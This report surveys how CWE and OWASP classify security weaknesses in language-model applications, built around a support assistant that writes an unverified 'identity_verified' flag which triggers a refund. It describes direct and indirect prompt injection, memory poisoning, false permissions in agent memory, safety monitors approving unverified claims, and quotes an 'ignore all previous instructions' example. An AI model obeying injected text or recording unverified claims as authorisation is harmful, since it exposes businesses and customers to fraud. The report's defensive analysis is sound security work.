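# Security weakness classes in applications built on language models, and whether trusting model-generated state is a separate class

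## What a weakness is, and where a language-model application can go wrong

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers now build such models into applications that can act on this output to look up orders, edit files, send mail and pay refunds. Like all software, these applications have security flaws, and several public catalogues sort such flaws into types. The American non-profit MITRE maintains one of them, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists the mistakes that make software exploitable.

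An application can fail by relying on a value its model produced, such as a directory path, a stored memory or a flag reading "verified", as if a trusted party had set it. These catalogues have no agreed place for this failure. One could classify it as injection or poor input validation, treat it as something new, or place it under entries that predate language models but seem to fit. Choosing between these options requires some terms from ordinary software security.

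### Attack, vulnerability and weakness

*Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (Christey and Harris, 2009), a draft from the CWE project, uses a short program for a web guestbook as an example. The program reads a message type from the visitor's request, adds `/home/cwe/` before it and `.dat` after it, and opens the file with that name. The programmer meant visitors to read only files under `/home/cwe/`. But two dots in a path mean "one directory up", so a visitor who sends `../abc` gets `/home/abc.dat`.

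Sending `../abc` is the attack, an attempt to reach something that the security policy forbids that visitor to access. The vulnerability is the exploitable flaw in this guestbook. If a vendor shipped the program, the flaw might get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register of individual vulnerabilities. The weakness is the type of mistake behind the flaw. The programmer built a file name from outside input and did not confine the result to the intended directory. Unrelated programs can contain the same mistake.

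Catalogues name weaknesses after the underlying mistake because earlier descriptions proved hard to learn from. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* reports that before CWE, similar problems went by different names, and some descriptions gave the method of attack or the damage but not the condition that allowed it. PLOVER, a forerunner of CWE, sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into roughly 290 types. Since a patch repairs only one product, naming the mistake helps developers look for it in others, and it lets toolmakers test whether their scanners find it.

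Naming a weakness still takes judgment. Christey and Harris attach several accurate labels to the few guestbook lines that lead from the request to the file: relative path traversal, external control of a file name, and improper input validation. They add that the focal point of a weakness can depend on the analyst's perspective, so two people can agree on what the code does and still disagree about what to call the weakness.

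### One cycle of the application

One example is a shop's support assistant in which the model sits between the page where customers type and the backend services, which include databases, memory stores and external tools. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) gives this general layout for web applications of this kind. A single request crosses four trust boundaries, which are lines where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one.

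The application first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the customer's message and documents it has fetched, such as the order record, the returns policy and a PDF the customer attached. This is the first boundary, where text from outside joins the developer's text in a single input.

The model then produces either an answer for the customer or a tool call, a structured request with arguments that the application carries out. That output crosses a boundary into code that can act. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a widely used list of risks, advises developers to treat the model as they would any other user and validate its responses before they reach backend functions. Checks on the incoming message cannot replace this validation, because the dangerous text may not exist until the model generates it. In an example from Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian,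 the request "Dump all the contents of the users table" contains no database code, and the model writes the query.

Next the application acts, usually with its own credentials. At this third boundary, the payment service receives a request from a caller it recognises, and the request may not show how much of it came from a stranger's message. NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* explains that an attacker who can get the model to call an interface can therefore use that interface as if they had direct access to it.

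Finally, the application stores the result in the conversation history, a memory, a database row or a file. On a later turn, the stored value goes into a new prompt, or ordinary code uses it to make a decision. Developers can easily overlook the boundary at this point. The value looks like the application's own data because it comes from the application's storage, but an outsider may have shaped it two steps earlier.

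### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Databases let a developer send a command and its values separately, using a parameterised query, so that a value never turns into a command. Prompts have no equivalent, because instructions and documents reach the model as one sequence of text and the model's response depends on all of it. MITRE lists the resulting weakness as CWE-1427, in which an application builds prompts so that the model fails to distinguish outside input from the developer's directives. According to the longer description, which GCVE's *CWE 1427* reproduces, this happens because developers design models to treat all instructions as legitimate, which often leaves the model no way to identify the malicious ones.

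Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model act against the intent of the developer or the user. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text, and indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as the attached PDF. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. An injection can have that aim, but it can also target a tool or private data.

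*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) describes StruQ, a defence that retrains a model to treat prompts and user data as separate channels, and credits it with eliminating nearly all injection attempts. This separation is a learned tendency that rarely fails, whereas the parameterised query is a rule that the database applies every time.

Even if instructions and data were perfectly separated, a model could still record an unverified claim as fact. Suppose the PDF contains no instruction and only states that a clerk confirmed the customer's identity on 3 May. The model may correctly treat that statement as data and still write into a record that the identity was confirmed.

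### What the model writes, and who can influence it

Model-generated state is any value that a model produces and the application keeps or reads back. Wu and colleagues offer a way to work out who can influence it. They studied GPTs, the customised assistants that people build on OpenAI's platform, and treat the chat history as an "attacker-writable state variable". One attacker in their threat model can only send messages. Another controls web pages or other material that the assistant's tools fetch, and so writes to the history indirectly. A third can add files to the assistant's knowledge store, which enter the history when the assistant retrieves them. None of these attackers can edit the builder's instructions, but text in the history can override the effect of those instructions.

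Applied to the support assistant, the same reasoning gives the following picture.

| Kind of state | Example | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | The order number and amount in a refund request | The customer, and the authors of any document or tool result in the prompt |
| Plans | "Look up the order, then refund it" | The same people, and whoever shaped the results of earlier steps |
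| Flags | `identity_verified` | The same people, unless the application lets only a separate identity service set the field |
| Memories | "This customer has standing approval for refunds" | Anyone who influenced the conversation behind the memory, and anyone who can write to the memory store |
| Conversation history | Earlier messages, answers and tool results | The customer on every turn, and the owners of fetched pages |
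| Files | A case note or a generated report | Anyone who influenced the text, and anyone with write access to the folder |

The model writes only part of the conversation history, but applications commonly store and replay the whole history, including the customer's messages, as one object.

The table leaves out one influence, the model's own error, which involves no outsider. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, gave models an organisation's record of permissions, amendments and revocations and had them maintain a memory of who was allowed to do what. In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a vendor, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a bookkeeping record, which has no authority over permissions, lists the vendor under lunches and reception refreshments. The model copies this broader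 category into memory, so an order for refreshments looks permitted to a second model that sees only the memory.

The memories in the worst-performing condition were structured records that had to pass a schema check, an automatic test of fields and data types. When models updated these records piece by piece, they created false permissions for up to 45.4% of the unauthorised requests, and once a false permission existed, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Repeated revision caused much of the harm. Models that wrote the structured memory once from the full history led to unauthorised actions 0.8% of the time on average, compared with 27.7% for models that kept revising their own earlier version. The cases are synthetic, and the researchers planted misleading statements in them, so the rates are weak evidence of how often deployed products fail. The results do show that a well-formed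 record can come to contain a false permission without an attacker.

### The refund

Now let the support assistant handle a refund. A customer writes that someone on the phone has already confirmed her identity and that the shop owes her 480 dollars for a returned camera. The assistant writes this record:

`{"identity_verified": true, "refund": 480}`

The application checks the record's format. The first field must hold true or false, and the second must hold a number below the shop's limit of 500. Both fields pass, so the application stores the record, even though nobody verified the customer. That night a payment job reads the record and sends the money.

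Perhaps she lied, an attached document carried an injected instruction, or the model filled in the field wrongly. The stored record is the same in every case, and it also matches that of a customer whom a clerk did verify. No inspection of these two fields, however strict, can therefore distinguish the good payment from the bad one. The payment job would need information from outside the record about whether an identity service set the flag or only the model did. This information concerns the value's provenance, meaning where it came from and who could influence it.

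So did the developers check the input badly, or did they let the payment job rely on the wrong party?

Whether the old label fits depends on how broadly "input validation" is defined. In the narrow sense it covers form and range, and the record passed. In the broad sense it covers any property the application needs, including that the value came from somebody entitled to set it, so a check was missing and the label fits. Christey and Harris complained in 2009 that input validation was a vague and heavily abused concept. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* uses a different word, reliance, for a security-relevant assumption that something has a given property, and warns that weaknesses can follow when nothing guarantees the property. Its example is an access check that looks up the name belonging to a network address, although an attacker can forge the answer. The payment job looks much like this example.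 OWASP's advice to treat the model as any other user supports either reading, since it asks for validation, but no sensible application would let users set their own "verified" field, even to a well-formed value.

The name given to a weakness can change how a developer fixes it. If it is called "improper input validation", the developer may tighten the schema and lower the limit to 400 dollars, but a false claim for 390 would still go through. Explaining that the payment depends on a flag the model can set gives the developer a reason to stop the model from setting it.

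### A working label and its neighbours

In the refund, a security decision relied on model-generated state as if a trusted party had set it. A security decision is a point where the application grants, refuses or limits an action. This report uses "model-state trust failure" as a working label for this kind of failure, leaving open whether it is a separate class. A fresh search found no proposal under that name and no catalogue entry for it. The catalogue finding is provisional because CWE 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) dates to 28 October 2026, added 16 weaknesses.

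Similar names exist, most of them recent. The closest is "verification-status laundering", from Hu (2026), *Silence Is Endorsement*. It happens when a claim that somebody authorised an action passes from one component to the next and loses the note that nobody verified it. Hu gave language models acting as safety monitors the same risky action and the same claim, with and without the mark "(UNVERIFIED)". Removing the mark raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Other monitors approved nearly everything even with the mark, so removing it could raise their approval only slightly. Most of the monitors were small, older models, and all of them made their decisions by reading prose. The refund job is instead plain code that reads a flag, and its record format never had a place for an "unverified" mark.

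Cerruti and colleagues call their version "endogenous authorization laundering", where "endogenous" means that the system's own memory creates the false permission. Both papers distinguish their failure from prompt injection because no attacker needs to insert anything. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that the failure is a new weakness, because prompt injection is an attack rather than a weakness.

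Other names fit less closely. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes "laundering channels" through which untrusted text gains authority, for instance when an agent summarises it or a trusted tool repeats it, but an adversary drives that process. *SoK* (2025) traces most threats in agent interactions to a mismatch between trust evaluation and authorisation policies, which is broad enough to cover the refund and many other cases. The subject of *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) is less close than its title suggests. A forum summary, *Research: Unvalidated Trust in LLMs and Agent Pipelines*, lists patterns such as models treating configuration-like data as commands, and notes that the work involved no tool use or real execution. In *The Agent Trusts the Answer*, on the blog Security Unlocked, "LLM output trust failure" refers to frameworks that pass model output to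 something that executes it, which is much closer to ordinary code injection than to a false flag in a valid record.

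## How the Common Weakness Enumeration classifies these failures

CWE arranges weaknesses in a tree, from general to particular. Four of its entries are specific to artificial intelligence, and two of those are relevant to the refund. CWE-1426 covers applications that fail to validate a model's output, and CWE-1427 covers applications that build prompts badly. CWE places both under failures to neutralise data, that is, to make it harmless to the component that will interpret it. But nothing in the record `{"identity_verified": true, "refund": 480}` needs neutralising, so either the refund belongs elsewhere in the tree or the two entries cover more than their position suggests.

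### Levels and dimensions

CWE groups weaknesses mainly by behaviour, meaning what the software does or fails to do, with little regard for how people detect a weakness or when developers introduce it, according to the official description of the complete tree reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-1000 View Detail* (2008). The tree has ten top-level entries, called pillars, by the count in Risk Based Prioritization's *cwe 1000*. Each pillar names a broad theme, and the most relevant to the refund is CWE-707, Improper Neutralization.

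Classes, bases and variants sit below the pillars, in order of increasing detail. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* explains these levels by how many dimensions, or aspects of a weakness, an entry specifies. The five dimensions are behaviour, property, resource, technology and language. A class typically specifies one or two of behaviour, property and resource. A base specifies two or three of the five dimensions, and a variant specifies three to five.

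For example, CWE-77, command injection, is a class that covers any product that builds a command partly from outside input and fails to neutralise the parts that could change what the command does. CWE-78 is a base that covers the same mistake in a more specific resource, operating system commands. Likewise, the base CWE-94 covers code that a program builds from outside input, while the variant CWE-95 covers only code that the program passes to a function such as `eval`, which runs text as code. The guestbook's `../abc` flaw belongs to the base CWE-22, path traversal.

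"Class" therefore has a technical meaning in CWE that it lacks in the question of whether trusting model-generated state is a separate class. A CWE entry for that failure would name a technology, so it would probably be a base or a variant. Its place in the tree would depend on which dimension distinguishes it from existing weaknesses. If the only difference from an older weakness is that a language model wrote the value, the difference is one of technology, and the new entry would belong under the older one. The case for a separate place in the tree is much stronger if no existing entry covers the behaviour or property involved.

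A weakness can belong in more than one place in the tree. In a comparison of its views, MITRE calls mutual exclusivity a goal that needs further work and reports that entries average more than one parent. Risk Based Prioritization warns that people can still classify a weakness ambiguously, because they take different perspectives or because part of the hierarchy is incomplete. So even if the refund fits one entry, it may also fit others.

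### Mistakes inside the model: CWE-1039 and CWE-1434

Two of the AI entries concern how often, or how easily, a model makes mistakes. MITRE defines one of them, CWE-1039, as a class covering products that use machine learning or another automated mechanism to recognise complex inputs, such as images or audio, but do not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to make the mechanism misidentify them. For example, a door camera might mistake an altered photograph for an employee's face.

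CWE-1434, a base-level weakness, covers products that rely on a generative model whose inference parameters produce an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs. Inference parameters are settings for how the model generates text, such as temperature, which controls how random its choices are.

Either entry could describe an error made before the refund. If the shop had set the temperature too high, the model might have filled in `identity_verified` at random. A better setting would only make such errors rarer, and a customer could still lie to a model that records her claim accurately. Neither definition covers the later step, where the payment job treats the flag as proof.

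### Prompt construction: CWE-1427

Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian proposed CWE-1427 to MITRE in June 2024. CWE's AI working group commented on the proposal, and the entry appeared in CWE 4.16 on 19 November 2024. It is a base-level weakness whose parent is the class-level weakness CWE-77, command injection.

An example in MITRE's full entry illustrates the reason for the choice of parent. An application inserts two CWE numbers from a visitor into the sentence "Explain the difference between {} and {}" and sends the result to a chatbot as a command. A visitor can add a second command by typing a number followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate poem, much as an attacker adds a second instruction to an operating-system command. The developer fixes this by checking that each input consists of "CWE-" followed by digits.

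That check works because legitimate input has a very narrow form. A support assistant has to accept ordinary prose, and no pattern separates legitimate prose from malicious prose. The entry nonetheless rates sanitising user-controlled input as highly effective, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that a model often cannot tell which instructions are malicious. The same recommendation also includes designing the application to identify user-controlled input as untrusted. For the refund, this would help more than sanitising if the record was still marked as untrusted when the payment job read it.

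In a second example, which involves no harmful characters, a joke-telling assistant has a secret token in its instructions and repeats it when a user asks about the secret. The entry first suggests adding an instruction to refuse such requests, and claims that this significantly reduces the risk. It then suggests redesigning the application so that the instructions contain no secret, since anything the model receives may appear in its output. The redesign works without neutralising anything, because the application no longer depends on the model to keep a secret. The shop needs to do something similar with its flag.

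Every CWE entry includes advice on root-cause mapping, which means assigning a vulnerability to the entry for the mistake that made it possible. CWE-1427 has the status "Allowed" because it is a base, a preferred level for mapping. Under its mapping advice, however, analysts should check that the problem involves poor neutralisation while the application builds the prompt. If the main concern is that the prompt drew on third-party sources "that should not have been trusted", as can happen in indirect prompt injection, the root cause might be a different weakness.

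The entry therefore separates failing to neutralise data from trusting the wrong source. It doesn't specify which other weakness would apply, and it covers only what goes into a prompt, while the error in the payment job involved a value that came out of the model. The distinction also applies to model output, because cleaning a value and deciding whether to trust it are different tasks wherever the value comes from.

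A vulnerability can also involve several weaknesses in sequence, which CWE calls a chain. In one real case listed in the entry, a library that uses a language model to write database queries let an attacker alter a prompt (CWE-1427), and the altered prompt led the library to run arbitrary Python code (CWE-94). In another, prompt injection in an integration framework let an attacker make the service fetch data from any address.

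The refund would be a chain of this kind if the attached PDF had carried an injected instruction. Fixing the prompt would have prevented the loss in that case, but not if the customer had lied or the model had made a mistake. The payment job's reliance on the flag is the only mistake common to all three cases.

### Unvalidated output: CWE-1426

Of the four entries, CWE-1426 most closely describes the refund case. MITRE defines it as a weakness in which a product invokes a generative AI component whose behaviour and outputs nobody can directly control, and does not validate, or insufficiently validates, that the outputs align with the intended "security, content, or privacy policy".

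Taken literally, this covers the refund. Under the shop's policy, only an identity check can verify a customer. The application accepted an output that broke the policy, so its validation was insufficient. This reading uses "validation" in the broad sense.

The rest of the entry suggests a narrower meaning. Its only real case is a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but did not clean the model's answers, so a script in an answer could run in the reader's browser. The danger there is in the text, and proper escaping removes it. Escaping would not help a payment job that reads `true`, because the value contains nothing to escape and the job interprets it exactly as the developer intended.

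Three of the recommended defences examine or shape the model's output. Developers can compare the output's meaning with that of other text, check it with a separate monitor (often called a guardrail), or train the model on good and bad examples. A monitor given only the refund record could not determine who had set the flag. One given the whole conversation might detect that no identity check had taken place, but the payment would then depend on another fallible judgment.

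The remaining defence is to treat the output as untrusted and give it no privileges, which would have stopped the refund because a value without privileges cannot release money. MITRE also warns that developers may introduce the weakness by relying too heavily on input filtering and the model's training. In systems with several agents, it adds, output can trigger other agents unpredictably, and the damage depends on the tools those agents can use. These passages concern how much power an application grants to a model's output. Although the entry is classified under neutralisation in the tree, its definition and advice cover more than that.

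That position may reflect haste. Members of the AI working group drafted the entry in June and July 2024, and it appeared in CWE 4.15 on 16 July. According to MITRE, the working group and the project's leaders decided that publishing quickly and adding to the entry later would serve users better. They placed it directly under the pillar CWE-707, whereas CWE-1427 has a specific class as its parent. A base directly under a pillar has a general theme but isn't grouped with closely related weaknesses, which fits an entry whose scope they had not settled.

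### Why analysts should avoid CWE-1426

MITRE gives CWE-1426 the mapping status "Discouraged", so analysts should not normally assign it to real vulnerabilities. MITRE discourages its use because the entry might change substantially as researchers understand the area better, and because people often misinterpret such an entry. They might use it for output problems unrelated to validation, or as a label for prompt injection, an attack that works against many different weaknesses. Analysts should first investigate whether the root cause is another well-known weakness.

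MITRE compiles its yearly list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses from the mappings in CVE records, and it lists choosing a discouraged or overly broad entry as a common mapping error. A weakness without a usable entry will therefore tend to appear in such statistics under other names, if at all.

In place of CWE-1426, the advice suggests three older entries:

- CWE-77, command injection, for most attacks that add prompts to a model's input or output.
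- CWE-94, code injection, where the application feeds model output directly into a component that parses and runs code.
- CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping of output, where the product should have encoded or escaped what the model produced.

These entries fit some of the support assistant's failures. CWE-116 would apply if the model wrote a script into a web page, and CWE-94 would apply if the application ran Python code that the model had written. The refund matches none of them because it involves no injected command or code from the model, and the record's format is intact.

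MITRE says its suggestions are not comprehensive, so this mismatch alone does not prove a gap in the catalogue. But an analyst who follows the advice has to search beyond the AI entries in CWE, where older entries about misplaced trust, such as CWE-501 and CWE-807, are obvious candidates.

The first suggestion, to map most prompt-injection cases to CWE-77, predates the more specific CWE-1427. Version 4.17 of April 2025 still included it, five months after CWE-1427 appeared. Two analysts could therefore follow official guidance on the same flaw and assign it different CWE numbers.

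The parent pillar is limited evidence that these failures are a form of injection, because the placement is a provisional judgment about a varied group of failures and was not made with a case like the refund in mind. MITRE does lean towards the injection view. It notes that many real vulnerabilities linked to prompt injection look like ordinary injection in which the harmful input arrives through the model's output, much as it arrives through the application's own database in second-order SQL injection. But MITRE does not say this of all of them, and it cautions that research on AI vulnerabilities has concentrated on attacks, impacts and defences more than on root causes, that the terminology keeps shifting, and that there may be too few well-documented cases to reveal patterns.

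### The AI view of April 2026

CWE 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, introduced a view called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (CWE-1448) but added no new weaknesses. A view selects and arranges existing entries for a particular purpose. This one contains 17 weaknesses that are unique to AI products or common in them and divides them into two overlapping groups.

| Place in the view | Weaknesses |
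|---|---|
| Only in the AI-specific group (CWE-1446) | Adversarial inputs to recognition mechanisms (1039) |
| In both groups | Unvalidated generative output (1426), prompt construction (1427), inference parameters (1434) |
| Only in the general group (CWE-1447) | Path traversal (22), command injection (77), operating-system command injection (78), cross-site scripting (79), code injection (94), eval injection (95), improper encoding or escaping (116), unnecessary privileges (250), dangerous file uploads (434), deserialisation of untrusted data (502), missing authorisation (862), server-side request forgery (918), template injection (1336) |

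The overlap is odd because MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* describes the general group as weaknesses that frequently appear in products without AI. An application without a language model is unlikely to construct prompts badly, and one without a generative model has no generative output to validate.

Nine of the view's 17 entries have names or definitions about failing to neutralise, encode or escape something, and CWE-1426 belongs with them because of its parent entry. The view omits the general entry for improper input validation, CWE-20, and the trust entries, CWE-501 and CWE-807. Someone trying to classify the refund using only this view would find mostly injection weaknesses. The selection reflects which flaws people have commonly reported more than which flaws are possible, and MITRE expects to update the view often.

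Two of the general entries do concern privileges and authorisation. CWE-250 covers products that perform an operation with more privileges than the operation needs, and the view lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for it. CWE-862 covers products that perform no authorisation check when someone attempts an action. It would fit a payment service that paid anyone on request. The shop's payment job does perform a check, but only of a model-generated flag that proves nothing, so CWE-862 applies only if checking that flag counts as no check at all.

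MITRE recommends that anyone choosing between entries ask whether a weakness is unique to AI, in which case a high-level pillar or class might still apply, or a general weakness that happens to appear in AI-related software. The refund case has elements of both. Any software can rely on an unverified flag, but here the language model turns a stranger's prose into a well-formed field, which makes the flag look as though the application had set it.

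In a research note attached to both the view and the general group, MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI products are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit, a problem the working group has discussed many times. MITRE also plays down the distinction between control (instructions) and data, which AI researchers often treat as fundamental. Most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, so it matters little whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or, as in a trained model, data.

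Language models mix instructions with data in a way that databases do not, but under CWE's scheme that alone would not justify a separate entry. A proposer would have to identify a distinct insecure behaviour. In the refund case, that behaviour belongs to the payment job, which is ordinary code that releases money based on a flag any customer can influence. Determining whether CWE already describes that behaviour requires checking its older entries.

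### CWE 5.0

The 28 October 2026 release changed how CWE records relations between weaknesses. MITRE added 16 weaknesses, bringing the total to 956, and introduced three views and nine new groupings for a guide to secure Python programming. CWE previously called groupings "categories", and MITRE renamed them so that people wouldn't confuse them with classes. MITRE's change report also lists three retired entries, on temporary files, unchecked errors and session expiry, none of them about AI.

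An entry can now state explicitly whether a weakness is about a behaviour, a resource or a technology, which readers previously had to infer from the wording. Links between entries can also record which of these dimensions differs, for example when a child describes a more specific kind of resource than its parent. Anyone proposing an entry for model-state trust failure could use this format to state whether it differs from an older weakness in more than its technology.

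MITRE also created a relation called "Overlaps" for the uncommon case in which several weaknesses share part of their scope. It is symmetric, so neither entry ranks above the other. Earlier versions already allowed an entry to have several parents, but a parent link implies that one weakness is a special case of the other. With "Overlaps", MITRE could record that a trust failure overlaps with poor validation without calling it a kind of poor validation.

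The CWE has not used the relation for CWE-1426 or CWE-1427. MITRE's report of changes between versions 4.20 and 5.0 lists every changed link under both entries it connects, and it lists none for either of these. CWE-1426 gained explicit dimensions and revised notes on maintenance and research gaps, but its definition, parent and mapping advice stayed the same. CWE-1427 received only new or revised examples. The "Discouraged" status of CWE-1426 dates from version 4.17, and version 4.20 revised the mapping notes of more than 15 entries, so anyone assigning CWE-1426 today should check its current status.

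Related entries also changed little. MITRE removed the nickname "Command Injection" from the title of CWE-77. It gave the pillar CWE-707 a new description and added or changed some of its links, but CWE-707 is still the parent of CWE-1426. MITRE also reworded the description of CWE-1039 and left CWE-1434 unchanged.

One of the 16 new weaknesses, CWE-1461, concerns hardware designs that behave differently in simulation and in the finished implementation. It is unconfirmed whether any of the other 15 concerns AI or trust in model output. No recorded links changed in the AI-specific group, so no new weakness joined it, and none became a child of CWE-1426 or CWE-1427. Links did change in the general group, which could mean that a new weakness entered it or that an existing one moved in or out.

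A new entry about misplaced reliance could also be listed among the older trust entries, outside both AI groups. There is therefore no sign that CWE 5.0 has a new AI-specific entry that covers the refund, but it may have a general one.

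## How risk lists and attack taxonomies divide the same ground

CWE sorts failures by the mistake in the software. Three other widely used schemes cover risks or attacks instead. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, lists and ranks risks to an application. NIST, the American standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and what the attacker can control. MITRE, which also maintains CWE, catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems in ATLAS.

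The same theft from the shop can therefore have a different label in each scheme, and all the labels can be correct. The important question for the refund is whether any of them describes the payment job's reliance on the model's flag.

### The OWASP list for language-model applications

OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications in August 2026. Its entries include an attack (prompt injection), a harm (sensitive information disclosure) and a design error (excessive agency), so one incident can involve all three. The table lists the entries in order, with the 2025 ranks as reported in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security company Invicti.

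| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Confidential data that leaves through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the model needs |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Compromised models, training data or software from third parties |
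| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Tampering with training data or with the model itself |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or disrupts the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False or unsupported output that people or automated processes act on |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Disclosure of instructions and other text that users are not meant to see |
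| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search layer behind document retrieval and memory |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Model output that reaches other components without adequate checks |

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, OWASP based three quarters of the ranking on a community vote and one quarter on incident data from public vulnerability databases. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

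The vote and the incident record disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the counts alone cannot confirm it. Databases may also record an injection under its consequence, for instance by mentioning only the code execution when an injected prompt leads a library to run an attacker's code. Misinformation had the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record.

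Unbounded Consumption rose four places and Excessive Agency three, although Invicti calls Excessive Agency's climb the biggest, contradicting its own figures. Improper Output Handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP widened its scope. The entry now covers control characters that a terminal or code editor acts on when it displays a model's answer. It also covers programs that automatically fetch an image or link named in the answer, since the request can carry private data to an attacker's server. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. Rank reflects priority, not how well the entry describes its subject.

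### OWASP entries that could cover the refund

Improper Output Handling is the obvious candidate for a existing class that covers trust in model-generated state. OWASP's 2025 entry defines it as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of model output before it passes to other components. OWASP distinguishes this from overreliance, a broader concern about depending too much on the accuracy and appropriateness of the output.

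The refund is a handling problem because a component received model output that nobody had adequately checked. It also looks like overreliance, because the output was harmless as data and the loss came from treating it as true.

The common examples in the 2025 entry favour a narrow reading. They concern shell commands, web scripts, database queries, file paths and email templates, where the receiving component interprets dangerous text. In one attack scenario, which is closer to the refund, a general-purpose model passes its response straight to an extension that has administrative functions meant for another, more privileged model, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. OWASP still describes the fault as missing output validation, although the scenario mentions no malformed text or injected code and the extension carried out an order that the model should not have been able to give.

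Others describe the risk more broadly. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, explains it as an application that "trusts LLM output too much" and passes that output on without proper checks. The part about too much trust fits the refund exactly, but the checks are again validation, sanitisation and encoding.

Overreliance no longer has its own entry. OWASP's *LLM02* lists it ninth in an earlier edition, and Misinformation took that position in 2025. Invicti reports that the 2025 entry dealt mostly with users who trust fluent answers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the new entry also covers incorrect or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence an automated workflow or an agent's action.

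The refund is a case of misinformation under that definition, whether the customer lied or the model made a mistake. One recommended defence is to ground outputs in authoritative, current sources, which could lead the shop to consult its identity service. But another is to have the model verify claims before it acts, which would leave the payment dependent on the model's output.

Excessive Agency covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. Infosecurity Magazine lists its causes as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. One could argue that the shop gave its assistant an excessive permission by letting it set `identity_verified`. Removing that permission would have prevented the loss.

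However, a developer who reviewed only the assistant's tools might miss the problem. The assistant cannot send money and needs only a tool that saves a case record. That tool became powerful when somebody wrote a payment job that reads the record, and a different team may own the job. Permission to save the record looks excessive only to someone who knows how other software uses the saved value.

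Hidden Context Exposure is a weaker match for the refund case because it concerns what people can learn from the application, and nothing leaked in that case. According to SC Media, hidden context includes the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and policy text. OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover all of it and never making it the only control for authorisation. A leak could still help an attacker, since a customer who learned that the record has an `identity_verified` field would know what to persuade the assistant to write.

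The refund could therefore fit under at least three entries in the application list, but none of them is specifically about relying on a value because the model wrote it.

### The OWASP list for agents

A separate list covers agents, which are systems that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with tools. According to Invicti, the 2026 application list explicitly separates the model as a component inside an application, which it covers, from the model as an actor with tools and memory that persists between sessions, which the agentic list covers.

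Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced the agentic list in December 2025. Its ten categories are:

| Code | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Text that the agent reads changes what it is trying to do |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent operates beyond its intended scope, for example with leaked credentials |
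| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Attackers compromise tools or components that the agent loads |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates and runs a command that gives an attacker control |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted information distorts the agent's later behaviour |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents exchange messages without adequate protection or checks |
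| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads and grows through connected systems |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Persuasive output leads people to approve harmful actions |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | Agents depart from their purpose, sometimes while concealing it |

Memory and Context Poisoning is the category closest to trusted model-generated state. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes adversaries who poison an agent's memory, its context window (the text the model can currently read) or the document stores it searches. They do this to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's reasoning or trigger hidden behaviour in other sessions or agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* describes one form in which repeated small "taints" gradually shift what the agent has stored, and another in which contaminated memory spreads between cooperating agents.

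The shop lacks some of these defences. The security company Aikido lists separating memories, filtering material before storing it, tracking where it came from and letting suspicious entries expire. PointGuard AI adds human review when an agent recalls a memory for a high-risk purpose. Tracking where material came from would help only if the payment job checked that record before paying.

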